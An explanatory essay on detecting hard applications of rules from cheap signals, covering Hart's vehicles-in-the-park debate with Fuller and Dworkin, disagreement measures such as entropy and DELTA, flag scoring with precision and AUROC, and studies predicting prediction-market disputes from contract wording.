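# Flagging hard applications of rules from cheap signals, without listing the possible interpretations

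## What makes a rule hard to apply, and what would a cheap flag look like?

A written rule uses general words to govern situations that its drafters could not list one by one. In most situations, people who know the rule and the facts easily reach the same verdict, but in some they do not. A *hard application* is a rule together with a set of agreed facts on which competent, informed interpreters defend different verdicts. An application is *settled* when they would all give the same verdict. Judges, forum moderators and, increasingly, language models apply rules to thousands of cases, and it would help them to know which applications are hard before they decide. The thorough method is to work out every defensible interpretation and compare the results. It takes less work to look for warning signs, such as a vague word in the rule or an unusual feature of the case, and to send only the applications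 that show them to a careful reviewer.

The stock example is a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls it the most famous hypothetical in the common law world. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced it in 1958 against the legal realists, who in his view had studied too many difficult appeals and so overstated how unsettled the law is. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of doubtful ones. A car falls in the core and a skateboard in the penumbra. (Fuller replied that even the car is settled only for someone who knows the rule's purpose, and Ronald Dworkin later pressed a related doubt.)

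Surveys support Hart on the skateboard, which is a hard application of the park rule as long as people have only the sign to go on. Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) found that a clear majority of laypeople say a skateboard is not a vehicle. But whether the rule covers skateboards depends on more than the meaning of "vehicle". Sytsma's *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence* reports a survey by Klapper, Schmidt and Tarantola, who described a ban on vehicles in a public space in six different ways and asked what it covered. Across all six versions, 80% of respondents said cars, 66% mopeds, 31% bicycles and 29% skateboards. In the version where the ban was prompted by a skateboarder crashing into a family, 59% said skateboards. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* (Tanswell, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which had participants compare potential vehicles in pairs,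 also found that both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influence judgments of violation.

### Four sources of hardness

A *vague predicate* is a term with borderline cases, such as "reasonable" or "large", and people most often suspect vagueness when a rule is hard to apply. "Vehicle" is also vague: Tobia's lay participants split almost evenly on whether an electric wheelchair is one. But not every application of a vague word is hard. Hart (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*, discusses the legal standard of a "fair rate". Some rates are so high or so low that nobody would call them fair, and the hard cases lie between these extremes.

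*Ambiguity* means having two or more distinct meanings. Sytsma's example is "table", which means a piece of furniture when someone is asked to set it and columns of figures when someone is asked to format it. If a conference allows each speaker one table, a speaker may know exactly which objects are furniture and which are columns of figures, and still not know what the organisers allow. Context usually removes ambiguity before anyone notices it. One dictionary that Sytsma cites gives four senses of "vehicle", including a film that shows off its star and a company set up for investment, but no visitor to the park has these in mind.

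*Open texture* is the possibility, present in any empirical term, that a case will arise for which the term's past use gives no answer. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 and described it as something like the possibility of vagueness, since a term with no borderline cases now may acquire one later. Hart's example is an electric toy car. The people who made the park rule had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they chose quiet over the use of those machines. They never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars, because the question had not come up. Hart uses the term more broadly than Waismann and applies it to ordinary borderline doubt as well, but the narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes open texture from vagueness. In Hart's view, better drafting reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because no drafter can foresee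 every combination of facts.

*Contested values* can divide interpreters even when they find the wording clear and the case familiar. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026), a position paper on computer-based tasks that resist automation, draws on the philosopher W.B. Gallie's 1956 account of "essentially contested" concepts, such as justice, democracy and fairness, whose correct application people permanently and legitimately dispute. If a city must hand out picnic permits fairly, one official will favour a lottery, another a queue, and a third priority for families without gardens.

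A rule can be hard to apply for several reasons at once. A skateboard is a borderline "vehicle", and it also raises a conflict between quiet and play. This matters for any easily computed warning, because counting vague words would not detect a toy car that nobody foresaw, and measuring how unusual a case is would not detect a familiar dispute about fairness.

### Hard cases and plain mistakes

The definition of a hard application requires agreed facts, so it excludes the many cases that are difficult only because the facts are unknown. Li borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, where information is missing, and equivocality, where people interpret the same information in conflicting ways. Whether the skateboarder was inside the gates is a matter of uncertainty, and a camera could resolve it. But people who had all watched the footage could still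 disagree about whether a skateboard is a vehicle for the purposes of the sign.

The definition also requires competence. A judge or a model that allows a car into the park has made a mistake, and the application is still settled. Mistakes can even produce a 50/50 split. In one of Tobia's experiments, some participants saw an invented word, "ailac", with the words that most often appear near "vehicle" in news text and some sample sentences. Only half of them concluded that a bus is an ailac, while roughly nine in ten or more of the people Tobia asked directly said that a bus is a vehicle. The first group split because they had poor evidence about the word, not because a bus is a borderline case.

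The opposite mistake is to assume that other people agree because one feels certain. Luu's *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* analyses the answers of 36,902 people to an online game that asks, item by item, what violates the park rule. A popular comment on the game said that every answer was crystal-clear. The commenter's answers matched the most common set, which 11.7% of players gave, but there were 9,432 different sets in all. These numbers exaggerate the disagreement over any single item. If 90% of people gave the same answer to each of 20 unrelated questions, only about 12% would give that answer to all 20. The players were also volunteers, most of them readers of one technology forum. Better evidence comes from the second and third most common sets, given by 8.5% and 6.5% of players, which differed only over a broken wartime tank that forms part of a memorial. The two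 groups agreed about everything else, and each would presumably have called the tank an easy case.

### Readings, and signals that do without them

A *reading* is a defensible way of understanding a rule that yields a verdict on the case at hand. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, gives two readings of the park rule for a scooter. On one reading, a scooter is enough like a vehicle for the purposes of the ban, so the driver pays a fine. On the other, it is not, so the rule does not apply and the driver pays nothing.

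To list the possible readings of a rule, an interpreter picks out the terms that could change the verdict, writes down the ways a competent person could understand each, works out the verdict for each combination, and discards the combinations nobody could defend. The application is hard if the remaining combinations give different verdicts. The number of combinations grows quickly. A drone hovering over the lawn raises questions about both "vehicle" and "in", and three doubtful terms with two meanings each already give eight combinations. Deciding which of them are defensible takes research. *Discovering Explanatory Sentences in Legal Case Decisions Using Pre-trained Language Models* (Savelka and Ashley, 2021) considers whether two restaurants with one owner share a "common business purpose" under a federal statute. A lawyer would look up how courts have used the phrase. Savelka and Ashley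 collected 26,959 sentences from court decisions for 42 such phrases, had eleven law students grade them, and found that most had little or no value. An interpreter also cannot be sure that the list of readings is complete. The canons of interpretation that might settle this are themselves general rules, as Hart observes, and need interpretation too.

A *cheap signal* is a quantity computed from the rule, the case or an interpreter's answer without writing out rival readings. There are four places to read one:

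- The text of the rule. A program can count vague predicates, and would score "no large vehicles" above "no vehicles".
- The case. A model trained on past disagreements can estimate, from the description of a skateboarder at the gate, how likely people are to divide over it.
- The relation of the case to earlier ones. A *novelty score* is a number for how unlike previously seen cases a new case is. A related measure is the distance from the nearest settled case, so that a van lies close to the car and a pogo stick far from it.
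- The interpreter's answer. A person or a model may hedge, report low confidence, or change the verdict when asked again.

We have some reason to expect the last kind to work for language models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model told to "minimize harm" may take harm to mean only physical injury, or to include damage to feelings and reputation, and may switch between these without warning. If it does, repeated questioning would expose the instability without anyone having to spell out the two meanings.

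To *flag* an application is to mark it as possibly hard because a signal passes a threshold. The flag includes no verdict or explanation.

### Stand-ins for hardness

Testing a flag requires knowing which applications are hard, which nobody can observe directly. Hardness is defined by what competent, informed people would defend, but researchers only have records of what particular people did. They therefore use three stand-ins for hardness, each of which gives a distorted measure of it.

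Split votes on a court show disagreement among competent judges, but they are an imperfect sign that a rule is hard to apply. A judge who disagrees may still sign the majority opinion, which hides a hard application. Judges may also divide along political lines over wording that is clear enough, which makes a settled application look hard.

Formal disputes show that somebody cared enough to object, but they are weak evidence that a rule was hard to apply. They include lawsuits, appeals and challenges to the outcome of a prediction market, where people bet on an event and someone must rule on whether it happened. Schauer traces this point to the legal realist Karl Llewellyn, who wrote that litigated cases are as unrepresentative of all disputes as homicidal mania or sleeping sickness is of normal life. Lawyers now call this the selection effect. A skateboarder facing a small fine will probably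 pay it even with a good argument against it, while a company with millions at stake may fight over a weak one.

Rater disagreement avoids this selection, since researchers choose the cases and put each of them to a *panel*, several human or model interpreters who judge the same application independently. He and colleagues did this with models on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and summarised the disagreement as entropy. For two verdicts, where a share *p* of the panel gives one of them, entropy is

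H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel divides evenly. The park survey shows how treacherous the raw number is. The 29% who would ban skateboards give an entropy of 0.87, and the 80% who would ban cars give 0.72. By this measure the settled example is nearly as hard as the hard one. It is difficult to believe that a fifth of respondents had a considered case for letting cars in. Some were probably inattentive, and the figures pool six versions of the rule, so that part of the division lies between versions. Context affects raters too. Sytsma suggests that Tobia's participants may have denied that a drone is a vehicle because the question came among pogo sticks and baby strollers, which would bring a toy to mind.

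Laypeople may apply everyday words much as judges do, which makes it less worrying to use them as raters. Tobia put the same 25 items to 201 laypeople, 232 law students and 96 American judges, and the three groups gave very similar answers, though the judges were somewhat more likely to say yes. About 700 judges were invited, so those who replied may not be typical. The result also concerns a single noun and may not extend to technical law.

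### Scoring a flag

Once a stand-in has sorted applications into hard and settled, four numbers describe how well a flag does. The counts below are invented.

| | Hard | Settled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all applications that are hard, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. *Recall* is the share of hard applications that the flag marks, 60 in 100, or 60%, and the *miss rate* is the share it doesn't mark, 40%. *Precision* is the share of flagged applications that are hard, 60 in 150, or 40%. Calculating recall requires counting the 40 missed applications in the second row, which an operator can find only by auditing unflagged applications.

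Precision falls as hard applications become rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Suppose recall is still 60% and the flag still marks 90 of every 900 settled applications, but only 1% of applications are hard. Among 1,000 applications, the flag then marks 6 hard ones and 99 settled ones, so its precision is about 6%. A flag that does well on a collection with many disputes may therefore produce mostly false alarms in everyday work.

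*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a signal without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the signal ranks a random hard application above a random settled one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5. For example, suppose a signal gives two hard cases, the skateboard and the wheelchair, scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three settled cases, a truck, a bus and a car, scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. It orders five of the six pairs of a hard and a settled case correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing signals across collections but a poor guide to how many false alarms a user will face.

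Two questions apply to every signal: whether it scores hard applications above settled ones, using a stand-in for hardness whose distortions are tolerable, and which hard applications it misses. In the last example, the wheelchair scored below the truck, so any threshold low enough to flag the wheelchair also flags the truck. A hard application that resembles settled ones in this way is an *ordinary-looking contested case*. A signal can miss every such case and still reach a high AUROC if these cases are a small part of the hard cases in the test.

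## Can a case be recognised as hard before the rule is interpreted?

Flagging hard applications without listing the possible interpretations looks circular, because knowing whether competent people would disagree seems to require first working out what the rule could mean. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about a closely related question, whether anyone can tell that a case is easy without interpreting the rule. Their arguments were about how judges reason, but they also apply to flags.

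### The argument from settled usage

Hart supplied most of the case for thinking it possible. The full argument needs four premises:

1. People can communicate with general words only if those words have standard instances, to which everyone applies them without doubt.
2. An application is easy when it matches a standard instance, because speakers already agree about it.
3. Elsewhere no such agreement exists, and whoever applies the rule has to make a choice.
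4. A competent speaker can notice whether the agreement exists before making any choice.

If all four are true, a competent speaker can recognise a hard application without interpreting the rule. Hart (1958) argues for the first three in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. He writes that doubtful cases share only some features of the standard case, or have features it lacks. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* he adds that such cases give reasons both for and against using the word, with no convention to decide between them. He likens the result to a crisis in communication, which people would presumably notice.

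But Hart does not argue for the fourth premise, and his own account of bad judging counts against it. He imagines a judge applying a law against taking a stolen "vehicle" across state lines to a stolen airplane. (The US Supreme Court decided a case like this, *McBoyle v. United States*, in 1931.) The judge, Hart writes, "either does not see or pretends not to see" that the word leaves a choice open. One way to go wrong is to pick out features of an ordinary car, such as that it is normally used on land, can carry a person and is self-propelled, and require exactly these of every vehicle. This checklist counts an electric toy car as a vehicle and excludes bicycles and airplanes, without marking any of them as doubtful. Hart thought it doubtful that any real judge had been quite so mechanical. But a simple program could easily be that mechanical, so a clear answer from a program is weak evidence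 that usage is settled.

In "Easy Cases" (1985), Schauer defended a similar view of easy cases in constitutional law. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35 years old, and nobody goes to court to ask whether a 20-year-old may serve. Because of the selection effect, court records omit an enormous number of such questions. Schauer later argued in *Formalism* (1988) that a rule's language can restrict a decision-maker's choice, and sometimes should.

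For Schauer, however, a case is easy only if a clearly applicable rule gives an answer and that answer fits the rule's purpose and the moral and political climate. The age requirement meets all of these conditions. Checking only a rule's wording covers just one of them, so it is not enough to show that a case is easy.

### Fuller's truck and the two sleepers

Harvard law professor Lon Fuller answered Hart in 1958. As Schauer explains, Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of individual words fixes the core of a rule. Fuller imagined that some local patriots want to mount a truck used in the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens consider it an eyesore and appeal to the ban on vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order, and in ordinary English it is as much a vehicle as any car. Fuller asked whether it falls in the core or the penumbra.

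Fuller had a different explanation of why the car is an easy case. Whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot, a noisy car must stay out. We know this "without thinking", as he put it, so we do not notice that we have considered the purpose. If he is right, people who find the car easy have already interpreted the rule, but very quickly.

His other example is a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger waiting for a late train at three in the morning, sitting upright and snoring gently. The other has brought a blanket and a pillow and settled down for the night, but has not yet fallen asleep. There is no doubt that only the passenger is asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the man with the blanket has been unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expects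 the answer to be no.

The truck is a weaker objection to Hart's later account than to his earlier one. By 1961 Hart described plain cases as familiar ones that recur in similar contexts and on which people generally agree. Few parks receive a request to mount a truck on a pedestal, so the truck is not a plain case, and a signal based on the whole situation might flag it. The sleeping passenger is a stronger objection. Delayed passengers often doze off in stations, and the word "sleep" clearly describes what he is doing. Yet one competent judge might free him because he is not the kind of person the law is aimed at, while another might fine him because the wording covers him.

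Whether the passenger's case is hard depends on whether competent judges would divide in this way. If all of them would free him, the application is settled, even though the verdict goes against the literal wording. Fuller collected no votes, so the closest evidence is from Luu's analysis of the online park game, where a memorial tank divided otherwise like-minded players. However, that tank was broken, unlike Fuller's truck, and the players were not judges.

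In *Interpreting Legal Texts* (2023), the philosopher Scott Soames calls a case genuinely hard when the legal texts, together with the nonlegal and nonmoral facts, do not determine the legally correct outcome. This can happen because the texts contain too little to produce a result, contradict each other, or produce a single result that is legally incorrect. Because this definition concerns what determines the right answer, it may not pick out the same cases as a definition based on disagreement. A careful reader can find a gap or a contradiction in the text, but could miss the third kind of case. A clear instruction that gives the wrong result, as the station law arguably does for the passenger, looks like any other clear instruction.

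Fuller thought that a statute's structure limits what a judge may do in the name of its purpose. He imagines a judge who reasons that a ban on selling absinthe is meant to promote health, that absinthe is healthy, and that the law therefore requires its sale. Fuller rejects this reasoning on this ground. The judge's verdict does not make the application hard, since nobody competent would defend it.

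### Dworkin's objection and Marmor's reply

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more generally, arguing in *Law's Empire* (1986) that judges use the same method in easy and hard cases. His early essay "Hard Cases" had seemed to accept that legal sources decide easy cases by themselves and that judges need a theory only for the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism*, the approach he is known for holds that how the past actions of legislatures and courts affect the law depends on the principles that explain why they should affect it. Under this approach, a judge needs some view of why a statute's words count, and how much, to hold that they settle a case.

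One of Dworkin's examples is California's speed limit, then 55 miles an hour. He argued that the limit is obvious because any competent interpretation of the state's vehicle code would obviously give that answer. The theory still applies, but nobody notices it because the answer is not in doubt. A person with very different convictions about justice and fairness might not find the question so easy, and might think the rest of us too confident even after reaching the same answer.

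Dworkin's account of an easy case is close to the definition of a settled application, since both require competent interpreters to agree. His objection is about how anyone could know that they agree. If he is right, judging a case easy depends on convictions that a community shares, and a signal fitted to the community's past verdicts will reflect those convictions too. It could label a case settled that outsiders would dispute.

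In *No Easy Cases?*, the philosopher Andrei Marmor argues that easy cases exist. He answers the criticism that no case is easy in the sense required by the view that the law settles some cases and leaves others open. Dworkin's better-known criticism of that view is different: he holds that legal standards govern the hard cases too. Marmor relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. If nobody could understand a rule without interpreting it, every interpretation would need a further interpretation, because it is also expressed in words, and the process would never end. People do understand and follow rules, so they must grasp some applications directly. Marmor concludes that at least some words have standard examples to which people can apply them without interpretation. On this view, a visitor who reads the park sign and turns the car around has understood the rule without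 interpreting it.

The regress argument is a good reply to the claim that all understanding is interpretation, but it doesn't answer part of Dworkin's objection. A person can see directly that a truck is a vehicle and still wonder whether a court should order the memorial removed. The court must then decide how much weight to give the rule's wording against its purpose, and Dworkin thought that kind of question required a theory. The regress argument also shows only that people must grasp some applications directly, without identifying which ones.

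The legal scholar Jonathan Crowe argues in *Not-So-Easy Cases* that judges decide easy cases by holistic intuition, and that easy, not-so-easy and hard cases differ in how far a judge's intuitions about the facts and the law yield a clear outcome. If he is right, a judge could use how clear the outcome feels to identify hard cases before starting any explicit interpretation. But hardness depends on several people, so one judge's intuition may not reveal it. Two judges may each have a clear intuition about the memorial truck, and those intuitions may be opposite.

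### The blurred edge of the clear cases

Even if people can recognise clear cases directly, they may not be able to find the point where the clear cases stop. A row of a hundred cars could run from a palm-sized toy to a family car, each about four centimetres longer than the last. Under the park rule, the toy is clearly not a vehicle and the family car clearly is, with borderline cases somewhere between them. But no particular car seems to be the first borderline case, because four centimetres can hardly turn a clear case into a doubtful one. Philosophers use the term *higher-order vagueness* for this vagueness in the border between clear and borderline cases.

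Logicians express the idea with an operator D, read as "definitely". Let V*x* mean that *x* is a vehicle. Then *x* is a borderline case when neither answer is definite:

¬DV*x* ∧ ¬D¬V*x*.

Higher-order vagueness arises when it is also indefinite whether *x* is a clear case:

¬DDV*x* ∧ ¬D¬DV*x*.

The operator can be repeated, so there may be further blurred borders between the definitely clear cases and the rest. Some philosophers believe that a vague word has a sharp boundary but that we cannot know where it is. Their view would not help someone who has to set a threshold, who still could not find the boundary.

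Defining hardness by disagreement still leaves it vague, because "competent" and "informed" are vague too, and so is the amount of dissent that should count. For example, it is unclear whether an application is hard if one judge in fifty defends the opposite verdict. Lambert and Grunewald (1991), in *Legal Theory and Case-Based Reasoners*, treat easy and hard cases as the ends of a continuum. Experts would not disagree at all about truly easy cases and would disagree sharply about hard ones. Between these they place a large class of cases whose outcome an expert would be comfortable predicting, while accepting that an unexpectedly persuasive argument or an arbitrary decision could prove the prediction wrong. They consider these middle cases at least as large a part of a lawyer's work as either extreme.

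A threshold on this continuum is therefore partly a choice, but there can be good reasons for choosing one value over another. Suppose that a review takes *r* minutes, that a missed hard application causes *m* minutes of later work, and that a review always prevents that work. An application is worth reviewing when its probability *p* of being hard satisfies *pm* > *r*, or *p* > *r*/*m*. If a review takes 5 minutes and a miss causes 100 minutes of later work, the threshold is 5%. An operator who doubles the estimate of *m* should halve the threshold, even though the cases are the same. Two neighbouring cars in the row may still fall on opposite sides of the threshold without differing in kind.

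### Correlation without understanding

The objections so far are strongest against the claim that a person or program can *know* an application is hard without interpreting the rule. Flagging requires only a weaker claim, that some easily measured quantity is higher on average for hard applications than for settled ones. Fever is related to illness in this way. A nurse can take a temperature without knowing which infection a patient has, and a high reading is a reason to look further, even though some feverish patients recover without treatment and some seriously ill patients have no fever.

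Fuller's and Dworkin's views are compatible with this weaker claim. If they are right, people interpret the park rule even when they exclude an ordinary car. But they reach the same verdict, and a program can use the record of their agreement as a signal without repeating the reasoning that produced it. The signal still depends on interpretation that other people have already done, so it is likely to be least reliable where there are few verdicts on similar cases.

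Early work on legal software drew a related distinction between shallow and deep models. Lambert and Grunewald discuss a 1989 paper in which the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon compared the two. The Latent Damage Advisor was shallow because it used experts' rules of thumb, while the British Nationality Act project was deep because its rules followed the terms of the statute. Bench-Capon thought that either kind could decide routine cases, but that a non-routine case required a deep model, including concepts from outside the law. His claim is about deciding non-routine cases, and flagging them is easier because it leaves the verdict to somebody else.

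Lambert and Grunewald's own program, OPINE, could decline to answer in a similar way. (Anne Gardner had already written a program to separate easy from hard questions in contract law.) OPINE compared a new case with stored cases twice, using a loose test of similarity and then a strict one. If both sets of similar cases pointed to the same outcome, it could predict that outcome. Otherwise, it examined the cases that appeared in both sets and could report that the facts allowed no reliable prediction. OPINE shows how such a signal could work, but Lambert and Grunewald had run only limited tests and gave no error rates, so we can't tell how reliable the signal would be.

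A flag that relies on correlation may fail when conditions change. In an invented town, 20 of 100 applications of the park rule involve unusual objects, and 12 of these are hard. The other 80 involve familiar objects, and 4 of these are hard. Flagging every unusual object gives a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. Then the town council issues a ruling on skateboards and toy cars that settles 10 of the 12 hard applications. Residents also begin to quarrel about delivery vans serving the park café, and 8 more applications involving familiar objects become hard. If the mix of objects stays the same, the flag now has a precision of 10% and a recall of 14%. Applications involving familiar objects are now more likely to be hard, at 15%, than those involving unusual ones. Someone who understood why people disagreed about toy cars could have predicted the effect of the council's ruling, but the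 flag would keep marking the same objects until somebody checked it against new verdicts.

A correlation also doesn't explain the dispute. A reviewer who receives the flagged memorial truck does not learn whether people disagree about the word "vehicle", about the purpose of the ban, or about which should prevail. Fuller complained that Hart made judging resemble the work of a library clerk who only has to choose the right shelf for each book. A judge, he wrote, must also treat the case after labelling it. Similarly, the reviewer still has to work out the readings of the rule for the truck, since flagging saves that work only for the cases left unflagged.

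## Do vague words in a rule predict which applications will be disputed?

The text of a rule is the easiest place to look for signs of future disputes, because a program can score it once, before any case comes up. Lawyers have long associated vague wording with trouble, and under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts can strike down a criminal statute that leaves ordinary people guessing at what it prohibits. *The Economic Costs of Ambiguous Laws*, by Giommoni, Guiso and colleagues, offers some evidence that courts also disagree more about badly written laws. It analysed the full body of Italian legislation and found that lower courts and the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, are more likely to disagree in cases involving poorly drafted laws. But the likelihood of disagreement also varied systematically from court to court, so the text doesn't fully explain it. Laws can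 also be poorly drafted without using vague words.

### Word lists, ratings and rubrics

The simplest text signal is a count of words from a list. *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses a list of 40 vague terms that experts picked by hand from 15 website privacy policies. According to the paper, a complete list of vague terms would make finding vague text trivial, but natural language is so rich that such a list may be impossible.

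An alternative is to learn from examples. Lebanoff and Liu (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies*, built the first collection of privacy policies in which people had marked the vague words and sentences, and trained models to predict the marks. Only some of the models used the surrounding words, which can matter a good deal. For example, "large" is vague in "no large vehicles" but not in the name "Large Hadron Collider". The marks show what a reader found vague, but not whether two readers would apply the sentence differently.

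Other word lists measure how abstract a text is. A dictionary published in 2014 by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert and two colleagues gives human ratings for about 40,000 English words, from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete). A program looks up each word of a rule and averages the ratings, on the assumption that rules full of words like "dignity" are less clear than rules full of words like "truck".

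A language model can instead rate the whole rule. The prompt describes a scale, such as 1 (extremely clear) to 7 (extremely ambiguous), and the model replies with a single digit. The rating reflects context, but it still isn't based on any particular case.

With a rubric, a model grades the rule separately for several possible faults, such as failing to name the source that will settle the matter. A program then learns from past disputes how much weight to give each grade. The resulting score therefore also depends on which rules led to disputes, unlike a direct rating, which depends only on the model's assessment of the text.

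### Text signals and human disagreement

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) compares word concreteness and direct ratings with how much a human panel disagreed. Its measure of disagreement is called DELTA, and in the paper, "ambiguity" means any division over how a rule applies.

Researchers wrote 20 alternative university policies on speech. Some were fairly precise, such as a ban based on the American legal test for incitement, and others were platitudes, such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The researchers also paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. Thirty American adults, divided evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy against all 20 cases. The researchers told them to apply the policy like a referee and set aside their own views of the speech.

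For each case, a rater answered whether the policy permits it and, separately, whether the policy prohibits it. A rater who says it is permitted and not prohibited counts as 1, the opposite pair of answers counts as 0, and any other combination counts as 0.5. If *x* is the panel's average, the disagreement on that case is

*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*).

Two verdicts drawn at random conflict with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). This is at most one half, so the formula doubles it to give a scale from 0 to 1. If seven raters in ten say that a case is permitted and three say that it is prohibited, *x* is 0.7 and the disagreement *d* is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. (Entropy, which He and colleagues applied to a panel of models, would be 0.88.) A policy's DELTA score is the average of *d* over all the cases.

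Because raters answer two questions, the measured disagreement can reach its maximum even when they all give the same answers. In one case, a mathematics instructor added the word "nonviolently" to a state loyalty oath. If all 30 raters answer that a commitment to truth neither permits nor prohibits this, each counts as 0.5, so *x* is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1, the maximum. Dong and colleagues intend this, because they regard a rule that doesn't settle a case as ambiguous. But these raters don't disagree about the verdict, so a high DELTA score can mean that the rule doesn't address a case, not that the application is hard.

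Dong and colleagues also built a version in which a language model replaces the human raters. The model generates 30 people with a stake in the policy, such as a university administrator and a student activist, then answers as each would. For 20 policies, 20 cases, 30 raters and two questions, this takes 24,000 short answers, which requires much more computation than rating each policy once.

Each method ranked the policies, and a correlation measured how closely its ranking matched the human panel's, with 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The simulated raters reached 0.48. Word concreteness had almost no relation to human disagreement, and direct ratings of ambiguity had only a weak one. A different prompt, which asked the model to imagine realistic cases and estimate how much people with different values would disagree about them, also did poorly.

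Concrete wording is a poor guide to whether a rule's applications will be disputed. For example, one of the policies prohibits expression that celebrates violence against a specific person. In one of the cases, a professor responded to the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk by posting that the word "karma" seemed appropriate. People who agree on what the professor wrote could still disagree about whether it celebrates the killing.

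The comparison covers only 20 policies, so even the correlation of 0.48 is uncertain. A standard approximation gives a range from about 0.05 to 0.76. The raters were also members of the public, not people who apply university rules for a living. The study is reasonable evidence that concreteness is a bad signal for this kind of rule, but it doesn't show precisely how much better simulated raters are than direct ratings.

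### Rules that sound clearer than they are

Dong and colleagues then built a set of rules to separate apparent ambiguity from actual disagreement. They modelled it on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and used 20 policies, 32 cases and 30 simulated raters from two opposing groups. Ten policies use vague, rhetorical language that both groups understand in the same way. The other ten use definite-sounding language, such as lists of criteria, but depend on a term that the groups understand differently.

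DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the ten least ambiguous. Both kinds of direct rating put the policies in nearly the reverse order, even though the prompt about disagreement warned the model of this danger. One of the prompt's worked examples was a requirement that new commercial buildings have net-zero carbon emissions, which sounds precise but leaves unclear whether buying carbon offsets is enough.

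The test set was built to expose the weaknesses of direct ratings, and the paper does not claim that its own method would hold up on a set built to expose that method's weaknesses. The "actual" disagreement also came from simulated people designed to disagree. The test therefore shows that a direct rating can get the order badly wrong, but not how often this happens with ordinary rules.

Vague words do lead to disputes over some real rules. In 2025 Polymarket, a prediction market, let people bet on whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) report in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that the market drew over $200 million in trading. Zelensky then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others said it wasn't, because the pieces didn't match or because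 he wore no tie. People proposed both "Yes" and "No" as the official outcome, and others challenged both. The final decision was "No", and many traders were furious.

This was a hard application in the strict sense, because the photographs were public and people disagreed about whether the clothes in them made up a suit. "Suit" is a concrete noun that a list of vague terms probably wouldn't include. Courts also hear disputes over plain words like this.

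A more detailed definition helps only up to a point, because the facts can still be unclear. The law firm Steptoe describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl, on which people had traded about $57 million. She appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket decided that she had performed. Its competitor Kalshi's rulebook excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument, but it was unclear whether she had sung, and Kalshi paid part of the money to each side.

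### Two attempts to predict disputes

Prediction markets are useful for testing text signals on a large scale because every contract has a written rule and a record of whether anyone challenged the outcome. When a market on Polymarket ends, somebody proposes an outcome, which becomes final unless another person challenges it within a set time. Nechepurenko (2026) explains in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* that a first challenge may simply reset the question for a new proposal. A later challenge can lead to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA.

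Hall and Paschal (2026) collected 10,000 contract rules from Polymarket and Kalshi for *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a Free Systems newsletter article. The sample contained more disputed rules than a random one would. They wrote a rubric of ten common faults with help from Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded each rule on each fault from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe ambiguity).

When the rubric prompt named particular institutions, such as the Federal Reserve or Billboard, as examples of good sources, the model relied on those names and did not recognise similar institutions in other fields. It was also too lenient towards contracts that let "a census of credible reporting" decide the outcome. Hall and Paschal replaced the named examples with general guidance and told the model to grade each contract by the weakest method of settlement its rule allowed.

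The best of several methods for predicting disputes from the ten grades had an AUROC of about 0.75 on contracts it had not been trained on.

Wen and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They gave four language models the text of a rule and its dates, together with 12 worked examples, and asked whether the event would be disputed. The test set had 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged 295 events, of which 186 were disputed, giving a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.63. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, its answers have an AUROC of 0.57, which is not much better than guessing.

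### Why the two studies disagree

The main difference is probably training. Hall and Paschal's model learned from thousands of contracts which grades went with disputes. The models in the other study had only 12 examples, nine of them disputed, and otherwise relied on what they had already learned about risky rules. The resulting predictions could be worse than chance. GPT-4o flagged about 46% of the undisputed events but only 26% of the disputed ones. A program trained on outcomes could have learned to treat such a flag as a sign that a dispute was less likely.

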